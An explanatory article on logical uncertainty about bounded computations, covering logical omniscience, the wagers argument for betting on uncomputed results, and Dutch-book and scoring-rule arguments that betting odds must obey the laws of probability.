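# Logical Uncertainty About Bounded Computations and the Wagers Argument

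## How can anyone be uncertain about a result that is already fixed?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. In the standard case, someone has the full text of a computer program, knows the input and understands every instruction, but still can't say what the program will print because working it out would take more time than they have. The subject lies between epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief), probability theory and the theory of computation. Its central question is whether such an agent should assign probabilities to the possible answers, and if so, which ones and why. One line of reasoning, the wagers argument, is that an agent that must bet before the program finishes needs odds, and odds behave much like probabilities.

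### Computations and their outputs

A computation is a fixed program run on a fixed input. Most theorists still model it with Alan Turing's Turing machine, which works on a tape of symbols according to a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one symbol and, depending on that symbol and its current state, either stops or writes a symbol and moves one cell along the tape. The table determines every step, so running the same program twice on the same input produces the same steps in the same order. If the machine stops, the computation halts, and whatever it has produced is its output. Some computations never halt. For example, a program that counts upwards in search of an even number not divisible by 2 will run forever and have no output. Whether a computation halts, and what it outputs if it does, is fixed before the machine starts.

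Turing also proved that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the computation will halt. Most logical uncertainty does not depend on this theorem. For example, anyone who understands a program that computes the trillionth digit of pi can see that it will halt, but they may still not know the digit.

Knowing that a result is computable is not much help to such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that a function counts as computable if some set of instructions yields its values, however long that takes. Some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe. So the fact that a question has a computable answer does not mean that somebody could find it.

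### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs may still not know what it will output, for either of two reasons. She may not know the input, because a coin toss she didn't see determined it. Or she may know everything about the set-up, including that the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, but not have had time to do the calculation herself.

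Her ignorance of the coin is empirical uncertainty. She can't resolve it by thinking; she has to look, or ask somebody who looked. Her ignorance of the digit is logical uncertainty, because with enough paper she could work out the answer without observing anything new about the world.

The coin has already landed, so its result is just as fixed as the digit, yet nobody finds it strange that she is unsure of it. The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* adds that when a toss comes up heads, the air currents and muscle movements involved meant that tails never had a chance, and people still say the probability of tails was one half. That probability describes how much a person knows about the coin and needn't describe any randomness in the coin itself.

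In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) asks his readers for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. He expects that they, like him, will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run. An ordinary laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit in moments, but Yuan knows of nobody with the resources to compute the 10<sup>100</sup>th in a reasonable time. The amount of logical uncertainty about a question therefore depends on who is asking and what computing resources they have.

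The coin differs from the digit, though, because the observer can imagine it landing tails without contradiction, even if it landed heads. If the digit is odd and she imagines it even, what she imagines contradicts the rest of arithmetic, and she would find the contradiction if she finished the calculation. Until she does, she can't tell which of her two possibilities is the impossible one. This is a problem for the usual way of representing uncertainty, which lists the ways things could be and assigns a weight to each.

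Most practical reasoning involves both empirical and logical ignorance. A poker player doesn't know which cards her opponent holds, which is empirical ignorance. Even if she knows the rules perfectly, she may not have worked out which hands those cards could make, which is logical ignorance.

### Credences and logical omniscience

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. For example, a person who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bayesian epistemology is the study of how credences should fit together and change, and its first rule is that they should obey the laws of probability. If exactly one of a set of possibilities holds, none should have a negative credence, their credences should add up to 1, and the credence in any claim should be the sum of the credences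 in the possibilities where that claim is true.

An agent that obeys the laws of probability must be certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has ever written down. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so its credence is the sum over the whole set, which is 1. A logical falsehood is true in none, so its credence is 0. The assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. The same problem arises in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, where *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. In the systems concerned, an agent that knows a claim automatically knows everything the claim implies.

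Garrabrant and colleagues show how this bears on pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the implication "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" follows from them too. (Adding a premise to something already provable does no harm.) The laws of probability include the rule that if A implies B, then

$$P(A) \leq P(B).$$

When A is "1 + 1 = 2" and B is φ, and φ is true, the agent must be at least as confident in φ's claim about the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the agent's credence in φ must be 0. An agent that is certain of the axioms can therefore assign φ only a credence of 0 or 1. Nearly everyone would answer one in ten, which breaks the rules whatever the digit is.

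To explain how a theory with this consequence became popular, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) points to the problems on which Bayesians first used it. Suppose the question is how strongly a coin is biased, and the evidence is twenty tosses. The hypotheses are few and easy to survey, and so are the logical relations between them and the evidence. Logical omniscience then requires such things as being at least as confident that the first toss was heads as that the first two both were, which anybody who understands the set-up can manage.

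Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and is asked to determine the status of Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The table has four rows, one for each combination of truth values for p and q. In the two rows where p is true, the formula is true because its last part is. In the two where p is false, "p → q" is true, so "(p → q) → p" is false, and a conditional with a false first part is true. The formula is true in all four rows, so it is a logical truth. Filling in the table is a small computation with a fixed result, and under the Bayesian rule the student should have been certain of that result before she started. Pettigrew thinks it plainly reasonable for her to start out unsure and grow more confident with every row, which seems right.

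Ian Hacking had come to the same problem through L. J. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability. Savage worried that his theory required people to act on the logical implications of everything they know, and gave the example of a remote digit of pi. Hacking replied that the difficulty was "entirely general", and the way Bayesians use evidence supports him.

### Why Bayes' rule needs the answer in advance

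Bayes' rule gives the credence that an agent should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The term P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence given that the hypothesis is true. To assign it a value, an agent has to know what the hypothesis implies about the evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, states that Bayesian testing requires each hypothesis to come with definite probabilities for the observations. Finding these probabilities often takes a long calculation.

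A small example shows the rule getting stuck. An observer finds a computer that is running one of two programs, and gives each a credence of ½. Program A prints 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. Program B always prints 1. She looks at the screen and sees a 1. For program B, the probability of this evidence is 1. For program A it is 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if the digit is even. With an odd digit the evidence tells her nothing, and her credence in A stays at ½. With an even digit she has refuted A, and her credence should drop to 0. The rule has a definite answer, and she can't find out which it is without doing the very computation that she has no time for. She might be inclined to put ½ for the missing term, since she has no idea about the digit. That gives

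$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + 1 \cdot \tfrac12} = \tfrac13,$$

which may strike her as a sensible compromise. But the ordinary theory gives her no licence for it, because on that theory the missing term is already either 0 or 1.

A famous case of the same kind comes from the history of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it from Clark Glymour and John Earman. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts at a rate that Newton's theory doesn't account for. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, entailed the observed shift, and he became more confident in the theory without having made any new observation. Since he was already sure of the old data, E, P(E) was 1, and so was P(E | H), where H is his theory. With those values,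 P(H | E) equals P(H) under Bayes' rule, so his confidence should not have changed.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and they have proposed several solutions. Einstein discovered that his theory implied the data. That is a logical fact, so a logically omniscient physicist would have known it as soon as he had the equations. Calculation never gives such a physicist a reason to change his mind, because he already knows what the result will be.

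### The bounded agent

A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory or computing steps. Every person and every machine is a bounded agent. A faster machine can finish more computations, but some will always exceed its limits.

A bounded agent can't avoid the difficulty by trying harder to obey the laws of probability either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that satisfying those laws itself takes computation, so we shouldn't expect estimates made with limited computation to satisfy them. An agent would have to find every implication before it could make sure that its credences respect them all.

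Some Bayesians answer that the laws of probability are an ideal, worth striving for even though no human being can attain it. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle what someone with ten minutes to spare should think about the digit. Others, following Bruno de Finetti, relax the rules so that an agent may have no credence at all in some claims. The logic student may then have no opinion about Peirce's law, but she still can't be 70% confident of it, because any credence she does have in a logical truth must be 1. Hacking and Pettigrew go further and count as possible whatever the agent has not yet ruled out by its own reasoning, even if it is contradictory.

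*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) discusses the two main proposals for what a bounded agent's probabilities should be about. One is to give probabilities to the outputs of computations. The agent takes a computation it lacks the resources to run, lists the possible outputs, and spreads its credence over them, such as 0.5 on "even" and 0.5 on "odd" for the digit of pi. The other is to give probabilities to all the sentences of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These infinitely many sentences include "This program prints 1 on this input" as well as famous open conjectures about prime numbers. The second proposal covers far more questions, but the usual consistency conditions on probabilities for sentences require logical omniscience again. Those conditions give every theorem a probability of 1, and a step-by-step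 record of a finished run is a proof of its output, so the true output of every computation that halts gets a probability of 1 before anyone has run it.

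## Why should an agent short of time bet on an answer it could compute?

An agent could avoid these difficulties by having no opinion about a digit until it has computed it. The wagers argument is that agents often can't wait, because they have to decide before the computation ends. If an engineer has to approve or reject a bridge tonight and the simulation of its load won't finish until Thursday, either decision is a bet on the simulation's result.

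The argument appears in several places, usually in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An agent has to choose among several options by a deadline, and how well each option turns out depends on the output of a computation.
2. The agent can't finish the computation by the deadline, or could finish it only at a cost greater than the benefit.
3. Doing nothing is one of the options, and it has consequences too.
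4. To choose sensibly, the agent has to compare the options, which means treating some outputs as better bets than others, or as equally good ones.
5. If the agent makes these comparisons consistently, for large and small stakes alike, they amount to odds on the possible outputs, and odds behave like probabilities.

Conclusion: the agent needs credences about the output before the computation ends.

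### A cookie for the trillionth prime

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a robot has ten seconds to pick a digit and gets a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends with that digit. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The robot knows that it could find the right digit by testing the whole numbers in order until it had counted a trillion primes, but ten seconds isn't nearly enough time.

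A robot that stays silent because it doesn't know the answer has still made a choice, and it is certain to get no cookie. If it names a digit instead, it may get a cookie, and it loses nothing if it is wrong. Naming a digit is therefore at least as good as silence whatever the trillionth prime turns out to be, and better if the digit is right.

The robot can also do better than naming a digit blindly. A number ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 is divisible by 2, and one ending in 5 is divisible by 5, so every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The robot can work this out quickly, and it rules out six of the ten digits. According to the post, the robot should be indifferent among the remaining four, which raises the question of whether this makes sense when one of them is the real answer and the other three are impossible. It does make sense for winning a cookie, because knowing that three of the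 digits are impossible gives the robot no reason to prefer 7 to 3 unless it also knows which three.

So far the robot has needed very little in the way of credences, because wrong answers are free. A bet with a penalty asks for more. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe someone who has to say whether a given number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but the person may also say "pass" and collect $1. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass on all but the easy numbers. (Fast tests for primes exist, so they assume that the person has no computer to hand.)

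Passing looks like a way to take part without having any credence at all. To see whether it is, let q be the person's credence in whichever answer they think more likely. On average, giving that answer earns

$$1000q - 1000(1-q) = 1000(2q-1)$$

dollars, which is more than the $1 for passing whenever q is above 0.5005. Somebody who cares only about average winnings should therefore pass only if they find the two answers almost exactly balanced. That would be an odd state of mind for a number drawn at random from the range that Halpern and Pass use in their formal version, the whole numbers below 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion). Fewer than one in twenty-five of those are prime, so a person who said "not prime" every time without looking would make over $900 a go on average.

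The person may still have good reasons to pass, such as being unable to afford a $1,000 loss or suspecting that whoever picked the number picked a tricky one. But these are reasons to think the bet is bad, and to weigh them the person needs some idea of how likely the number is to be prime.

The robot's winning digit is 3. *The Nth Prime Page*, Booker's online lookup service, gives the trillionth prime as 29,996,224,275,833, and entry *A006988* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the same value. A robot that said 7 made just as good a guess as one that said 3, but was less lucky.

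Booker warns users that a query may take up to ten seconds, the same as the robot's time limit. Booker and Carr explain in *The Nth Prime Algorithm* that his program uses a large stored table instead of counting primes from the beginning. The table divides the number line into blocks of 19,219,200 numbers and records how many primes each block contains. The program adds up these counts until it passes the trillionth prime, then does a short computation to find the prime within its block. A robot with a copy of the table might win the cookie every time, while another with the same processor and no table would have to guess. Whether an agent can finish a computation in time depends on what it has stored as well as on how fast it works.

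### When does computing pay?

The robot could not finish in time. Often an agent could finish, but only by spending time or money it would rather keep. Savage raised this case in 1967, in the passage that Hacking quotes and answers. Savage wrote that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit to comply fully with his theory, even though this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

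The theory doesn't allow for this because it assumes logical omniscience, which leaves nothing to work out. The question was still open half a century later, when Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restated Savage's challenge in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* as the problem of how to represent uncertainty so that people can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing".

For a single bet, a little algebra gives a rule to put in place of "always compute". Let s be the prize for a correct answer, c the cost of computing the answer, and p the agent's credence in the answer it thinks most likely. If the agent guesses, it wins the prize with probability p, so the guess is worth ps. If it computes, it is sure of the prize but has to pay the cost, which leaves s − c. Computing is better when

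$$s - c > ps, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < s(1-p).$$

The right-hand side is the prize multiplied by the chance that the guess would have been wrong. Computing the answer can't be worth more than this, because it changes the agent's winnings only when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong.

Suppose the prize is $8 and the agent thinks four digits equally likely. A guess is worth $2 on average, so computing the answer is worth at most $6. If computing costs $7, an agent that computes ends up with $1, which is less than a guess is worth. Savage spoke of waste only where the computation costs more than the prize. Here it costs less than the prize, but computing is still a mistake because the agent would do better by guessing. Computing is worth less when the guess is better, so an agent with a credence of 0.99 in one digit should pay no more than eight cents to make sure of it.

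The same reasoning applies to partial calculations. Before the agent notices that a large prime can't end in an even digit or a 5, it may give each possible last digit a credence of one in ten, which makes a guess worth 80 cents. Once it notices, a guess is worth $2. If the agent is going to guess either way, noticing this was worth $1.20 to it, and the full computation might still not be worth $7.

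The rule assumes that the agent values each extra dollar equally, that computing is certain to give the right answer, and that the agent knows how long computing will take. In practice, the running time is often the hardest to know. The number of steps a program takes on a given input is a fixed mathematical fact, but the surest way to find it is to run the program. An agent deciding whether to compute may therefore be logically uncertain about the running time as well as the answer.

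Halpern and Pass deal with this by having the agent choose a program to run, which they model as a Turing machine, and letting it be uncertain about how that program will perform. Their model has a set of states, which represent the ways things might be as far as the agent knows. Write w for a state, n for the number in question and M for the program. In state w, the program has an output O(M, w, n) and a cost C(M, w, n), and the agent's payoff u depends on both. The agent picks the program with the highest expected payoff,

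$$\sum_{w,n} \Pr(w,n)\, u\big(w,\, n,\, O(M,w,n),\, C(M,w,n)\big),$$

which is the payoff in each case multiplied by the probability of that case and added up. In their worked example a correct answer is worth 10 points and a pass is worth 1, but a program that takes more than 2<sup>20</sup> steps (about a million) costs 10. A correct answer that arrives late is therefore worth nothing, and it would have been better to pass at once. If the agent is certain that a program gives correct answers and has a credence of two-thirds that it will finish in time, running it is worth about 6.7 points.

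Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, show that the time and effort of computing can't fully explain why such an agent is in difficulty, and that its credences about the answer matter too. Suppose the agent has to say whether a number is prime, and picks its program after it has seen the number. One program prints "prime" and stops, and another prints "not prime" and stops. Both need about as little computation as a program can, and whatever the number, one of them is right. If computation were the only obstacle, the agent would simply run that one. But it doesn't know which one is right, so it needs some view about whether the number is prime to choose between them.

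Estimating p and c also takes thought, and the agent could ask whether that thought is worth the time, and so on without end. The same regress arises in any decision about how long to deliberate. The agent has to stop somewhere and act on an estimate it hasn't checked, or it will never place the bet.

### Type II rationality

The statistician I. J. Good called this way of choosing type II rationality, which means doing as well as possible after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Under type I rationality, the usual ideal, an agent picks the option with the highest expected value and deliberation takes no time or effort. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of bringing computation into decision theory to Good and to the economist Herbert Simon.

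A type I agent always computes the digit of pi, because it ignores the cost c when deciding. A type II agent computes when c is less than s(1 − p) and otherwise guesses. If computing is free, a type II agent also computes whenever p is below 1, because it can expect to gain by doing so. Good proved a similar result for evidence in 1967. Within Savage's theory, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and it makes the decision better if it might change what the agent does.

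On the type II view, it can be fully rational to bet on an answer one could have computed. People seem to make such choices all the time. Halpern and Pass cite a study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser of Harvard professors who could join new health plans. Older faculty, who already had a plan, joined the new ones much less often than new faculty did. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested, among other explanations, that people first decide whether to compare the plans carefully. Someone fairly happy with their present plan may reasonably conclude that the comparison isn't worth the trouble, whereas a newcomer has to choose a plan.

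Taking the effort of computation into account also explains purchases that the ordinary theory can't. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth a million dollars to whoever learns it. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The standard method values information by how much it improves the agent's choice by changing its probabilities for the facts that matter. Learning the first 20 digits leaves the probability of each possible secret at one in a thousand, so by that standard the digits are worth nothing. But they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and anyone who wanted the secret would pay for them. Halpern and Pass show that the digits have a positive value once the calculation includes the agent's choice of program.

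### Does a false answer promise a fortune?

The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* contains an argument that betting on fixed results leads to absurdity. An agent can bet on whether the googolth (10<sup>100</sup>th) digit of pi is odd, and its credence that the digit is odd is 0.5. Let Q be whichever claim is false, that the digit is odd or that it is even. Q contradicts the rest of arithmetic, and a contradiction implies every statement. (Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Anyone who accepts that a digit is odd must accept that either it is odd or they will win $1 billion. If they also accept that it isn't odd, they must conclude that they will win $1 billion.) So Q implies that the agent will win $1 billion. Since the agent gives Q a 0.5 chance, by this argument it should be willing to pay at least $500 million for the bet.

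The argument is clearly flawed, because Q also implies that the agent will lose $1 billion. By the same reasoning, the bet is worth minus $500 million or less.

The problem is the label Q, which stands for "whichever parity the digit doesn't have". The claim that the digit has the parity it doesn't have is plainly false and deserves a credence of 0. The agent's credences of 0.5 are in "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". One of these is the same claim as Q, but the agent doesn't know which, and it can't derive a contradiction from either until it has computed the digit. If the agent computes the digit and finds that it is even, it can prove that "the digit is odd" implies the agent gets a billion dollars, but by then its credence in "the digit is odd" has dropped to 0. The agent therefore never has a credence of 0.5 in a claim while knowing a proof that the claim implies the agent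 gets the money.

A more careful critic could leave out the label and appeal to the law that whenever A implies B, an agent must be at least as confident in B as in A. If the digit is even, then "the digit is odd" implies the billion, and if it is odd, then "the digit is even" implies it. Either way, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each parity breaks the law unless its credence in the billion is also at least 0.5. This version is valid, but it assumes logical omniscience, because it requires the agent to respect an implication it hasn't found. A defender of the wagers argument can reject that requirement, but must then accept that a bounded agent's credences will sometimes break the laws of probability.

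The LessWrong post considers whether the robot might get stuck comparing the value of a world where the trillionth prime ends in 1 with that of a world where it ends in 7, when at least one of those worlds is impossible and the robot has no idea what an impossible world would be worth. According to the post, the robot can avoid this problem because it cares about cookies, not digits. Similarly, someone who wins a cookie for calling a coin toss correctly needn't value heads or tails; they value the cookie and don't know which call will win it. For each digit, the robot multiplies its credence that naming the digit will win by the value of a cookie, then chooses a digit with the highest result. The terms of the bet specify what the robot gets if it is right and if it is wrong, and neither payoff is a billion dollars.

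Halpern and Pass do the same formally. Some of their states are impossible ones in which a composite number counts as prime. The payoff function directly gives the agent's winnings in each of these states, so nobody has to deduce them from false arithmetic.

This works well for bets, where the rules fix the payoffs. It helps less when the digit matters to the agent in some other way, because the agent may then have to specify what else would change if the digit were different.

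### Fixed outputs and random events

Another objection is that probabilities apply only to random things, and the output of a deterministic program isn't random. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, refers to "the fallacy of treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events". Critch and Krueger think that earlier models of bounded reasoners tend to make the reasoner confuse uncertainty with randomness. They name Halpern and Pass among the theorists who still tell agents to use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations. They also quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who wrote in 1991 that their own methods treated computations as random experiments, and that the results had "only a heuristic basis" for lack of a satisfactory theory.

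Suppose an agent thinks a program is equally likely to print 1, 3, 7 or 9. If each run were an independent random draw, the probability that two runs on the same input would print different digits would be three in four. Since the program is deterministic, the probability is zero. An agent that mistook its uncertainty about the output for randomness in the program would pay up to 75 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the runs differ, and it would never win.

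The wagers argument doesn't lead to this mistake. An agent can be certain that both runs will print the same digit while having a credence of one in four in each digit. Halpern and Pass's agent is also certain that the runs will agree, because in each state of their model a given program has exactly one output on a given input. The probabilities are spread over the states, so the charge of confusing uncertainty with randomness doesn't seem to apply to their model.

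Critch and Krueger have a stronger case when they doubt that a bounded agent's estimates can obey the laws of probability. Those laws give logically equivalent statements the same probability, but the robot may not. If asked whether the trillionth prime ends in 3, it gives a probability of one in four. If asked whether 29,996,224,275,833 ends in 3, it looks at the last digit and is certain. That number is the trillionth prime, so arithmetic guarantees that both questions have the same answer, yet the robot would offer very different odds on them. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent's probabilities over states already obey these laws, and their model counts the computation needed to run a program but not the work of choosing the best one. A real bounded agent would have to use computation for that choice too.

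Russell and Wefald recognized this difficulty. They used Good's term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that an agent makes in limited time, and said that such estimates can't obey the standard axioms. They considered how to revise the axioms without making the agent incoherent an important open problem, and didn't try to solve it. A separate argument is needed to establish whether an opponent could use such estimates to guarantee that the agent loses.

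The objection casts doubt on the fifth step of the argument, from comparing bets to having probabilities. The robot still needs to bet, because it has ten seconds whether or not primes are random, and it does better to say 3 or 7 than to say nothing.

### From ranking bets to probabilities

So far the argument has shown only that the agent needs a ranking. In the cookie game, the robot has to treat naming 3 as better than naming 2 and just as good as naming 7. It could do this without having probabilities. Suppose it assigned 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, and 0 to the rest. Those numbers add up to 3.6, so they aren't probabilities, but the robot would make the same guesses as one with a credence of a quarter in each of the four digits.

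The two robots would disagree about whether to compute the answer. With an $8 prize, the robot that uses 0.9 would value its guess at $7.20 and pay at most 80 cents for the right answer, while the robot that uses 0.25 would pay up to $6. An agent that has to weigh a bet against a sum of money needs to know how much the bet is worth, as well as which bet is best. But this doesn't yet show which robot has the right numbers, or why the numbers for the possible digits should add up to 1.

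The LessWrong post tries to close the gap with a theorem of Savage's, by which an agent acts as if it had probabilities if its preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions. The post claims that these conditions apply to bets on arithmetic "just fine". Savage's remark about pi is a reason to doubt this, because by his own account complying fully with the theory means computing the digit, so an agent that met all of his conditions would put everything on 3. The theorem alone can't justify a credence of one in four in each digit, and the post weakens the robot's powers of deduction to get that result. An agent that can't meet all of Savage's conditions needs some other reason why, for example, its price for a bet on "1 or 3" should be the sum of its prices for separate bets on 1 and 3.

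## How do betting odds become probabilities?

If an agent's price for a bet on "1 or 3" differs from the sum of its prices for separate bets on 1 and on 3, an opponent can trade one against the others and profit whatever the digit is. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti based the standard defence of personal probability on this kind of argument. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), they defined a person's probability for a claim as a betting quotient and proved that the person's bets are coherent if and only if these quotients obey the laws of probability. Bets are coherent if they allow no sure loss, or Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money in every possible case.

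### Odds, prices and spinners

A betting quotient is the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which an agent will take either side of a bet. John Norton, a philosopher of science, sets out the payments in *The Material Theory of Induction*. A bet on a claim with stake S and quotient q costs qS. If the claim is true, the agent collects S, for a net gain of S − qS. If it is false, the agent loses qS. An agent who bets against the claim receives qS and must pay S if the claim is true. For example, an agent with a quotient of 0.25 for "the trillionth prime ends in 3" will buy or sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

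Bookmakers usually quote odds. Someone who offers odds of a to b in favour of a claim is prepared to risk a to win b. The stake is the whole sum on the table, a + b, and the price is a, so

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Odds of 1 to 3 in favour give a quotient of 0.25, even odds give 0.5, and odds of 9 to 1 in favour give 0.9. (At a racecourse, "3 to 1" normally means 3 to 1 against, which is 1 to 3 in favour.)

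This definition doesn't require the claim to be about something random. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, applies it unchanged to mathematics, because anyone can say which payoffs they would accept on a mathematical statement. He considers only problems that an algorithm can decide, since a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation may have no defined outcome.

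Prices are an imperfect measure of credence, because an agent may be short of cash or dislike risk. MacFie treats a fair price as equivalent to the objective chance that matches the agent's uncertainty. One way to find that chance is to compare the bet with a lottery whose chances the agent knows, such as a spinner with part of its dial shaded. The agent chooses between getting $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and getting $1 if the spinner stops in the shaded part. If the shading covers 1% of the dial, the agent will probably prefer to bet on the digit, and if it covers half, on the spinner. At some fraction in between, the agent is indifferent, and that fraction is its credence that the digit is a 7. Both options have the same prize, so it doesn't matter how much the agent values a dollar.

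The agent can compare the two tickets even though the spinner is random and the digit isn't, because it only has to say which ticket it would rather hold. But the method produces one number for each possible digit, and so far nothing prevents the ten numbers from adding up to 1.2.

### Why the ten prices must add up

Suppose an agent has a betting quotient of 0.12 for each of the ten possible digits. An opponent sells it a bet on every digit, each paying $1 if that digit is right. The agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1, because exactly one digit is right, so it loses 20 cents. If its quotients are 0.08 instead, the opponent buys all ten bets from it for 80 cents and collects $1. Neither trade makes money for the opponent if the quotients add up to 1.

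The opponent needs to know only that exactly one of the digits is right, which the agent also knows.

The same trade shows what is wrong with the robot that assigned probability 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. These probabilities did no harm when the robot only had to name a digit, but if it has to trade at those prices, it will pay $3.60 for four tickets, only one of which can win, and lose $2.60.

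A similar argument shows that the price for "1 or 3" must equal the sum of the prices for 1 and 3. Suppose the agent's quotient is 0.25 for each digit but 0.6 for "1 or 3". The opponent sells the agent the combined ticket for 60 cents and buys the two separate tickets for 50 cents in total. If the prime ends in 1 or 3, the opponent pays $1 on the combined ticket and collects $1 on one of the others. Otherwise nobody pays anything, so the opponent keeps 10 cents either way. If the combined price were below 50 cents, the opponent would make the opposite trades.

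An agent whose quotients are never negative and add up to 1 is safe from any such scheme. Let q<sub>i</sub> be its quotient for digit i and S<sub>i</sub> the stake of its bet on that digit, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If digit i is right, the agent's total gain is

$$G_i = S_i - \sum_j q_j S_j.$$

Multiply each gain by q<sub>i</sub> and add up the ten results:

$$\sum_i q_i G_i = \sum_i q_i S_i - \sum_j q_j S_j = 0.$$

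The weighted average of the ten gains is zero, so they can't all be losses.

This leaves the agent a lot of freedom. It would be equally safe giving each of the four possible digits a probability of 0.25, or giving 0.97 to the 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. *Foundations of Probability*, another LessWrong post about a robot that likes cookies, makes the same point about a coin. The probabilities of the two sides must add up to 1, but the probability of heads could be 0.5 or 0.99999.

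The agent also has to know how the bets are related. In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, the robot starts with a probability of one half for each of the ten digits, because it hasn't yet worked out that exactly one is right. At those probabilities, it would pay $5 for ten tickets that are certain to return $1 in total. The robot can't see that it would lose money because, as far as it knows, all ten tickets might win.

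The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent prices can also benefit the agent. As Norton explains, a benevolent bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that guarantees it a gain, which Hájek calls a Czech book. An agent whose quotients add up to 1.2 could sell all ten bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1. The agent risks a sure loss when somebody else chooses which side of each bet it takes.

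### Penalties for wrong probabilities

The same laws follow from an argument without an opponent. The agent states a probability x for a claim, such as "the digit is odd", and receives a penalty once the computation finishes. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is smallest when the agent states its real credence.

The best-known example is the squared-error score, or Brier score. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. If the agent's credence is p, it expects a penalty of

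$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = x^2 - 2px + p = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The agent's report x doesn't affect the last term, p(1 − p). The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the agent's credence, p.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. A different penalty can reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the truth, the same person expects 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65. They would do best to claim complete certainty, for which the expected penalty is 0.40.

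When an agent states probabilities for several claims, its total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each claim. The agent that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.12 gets a total Brier penalty of 0.88² + 9 × 0.12² = 0.904, whichever digit is right. Giving each digit 0.10 would have reduced the total to 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.900 in all ten cases, so the agent can see that its probabilities need changing without knowing the digit.

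Predd and colleagues give another example, which fits the trillionth prime. One agent gives a probability of 0.95 to "it ends in 3" and 0.55 to "it ends in 3 or 7". This is incoherent, because the prime can't end in 3 without ending in 3 or 7. Another agent gives the same claims 0.6 and 0.9, and its penalty is lower in every case:

| Last digit | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 |
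|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| 1 or 9 | 1.205 | 1.17 |

They prove that this holds for continuous proper scoring rules in general. For any incoherent set of stated probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case.

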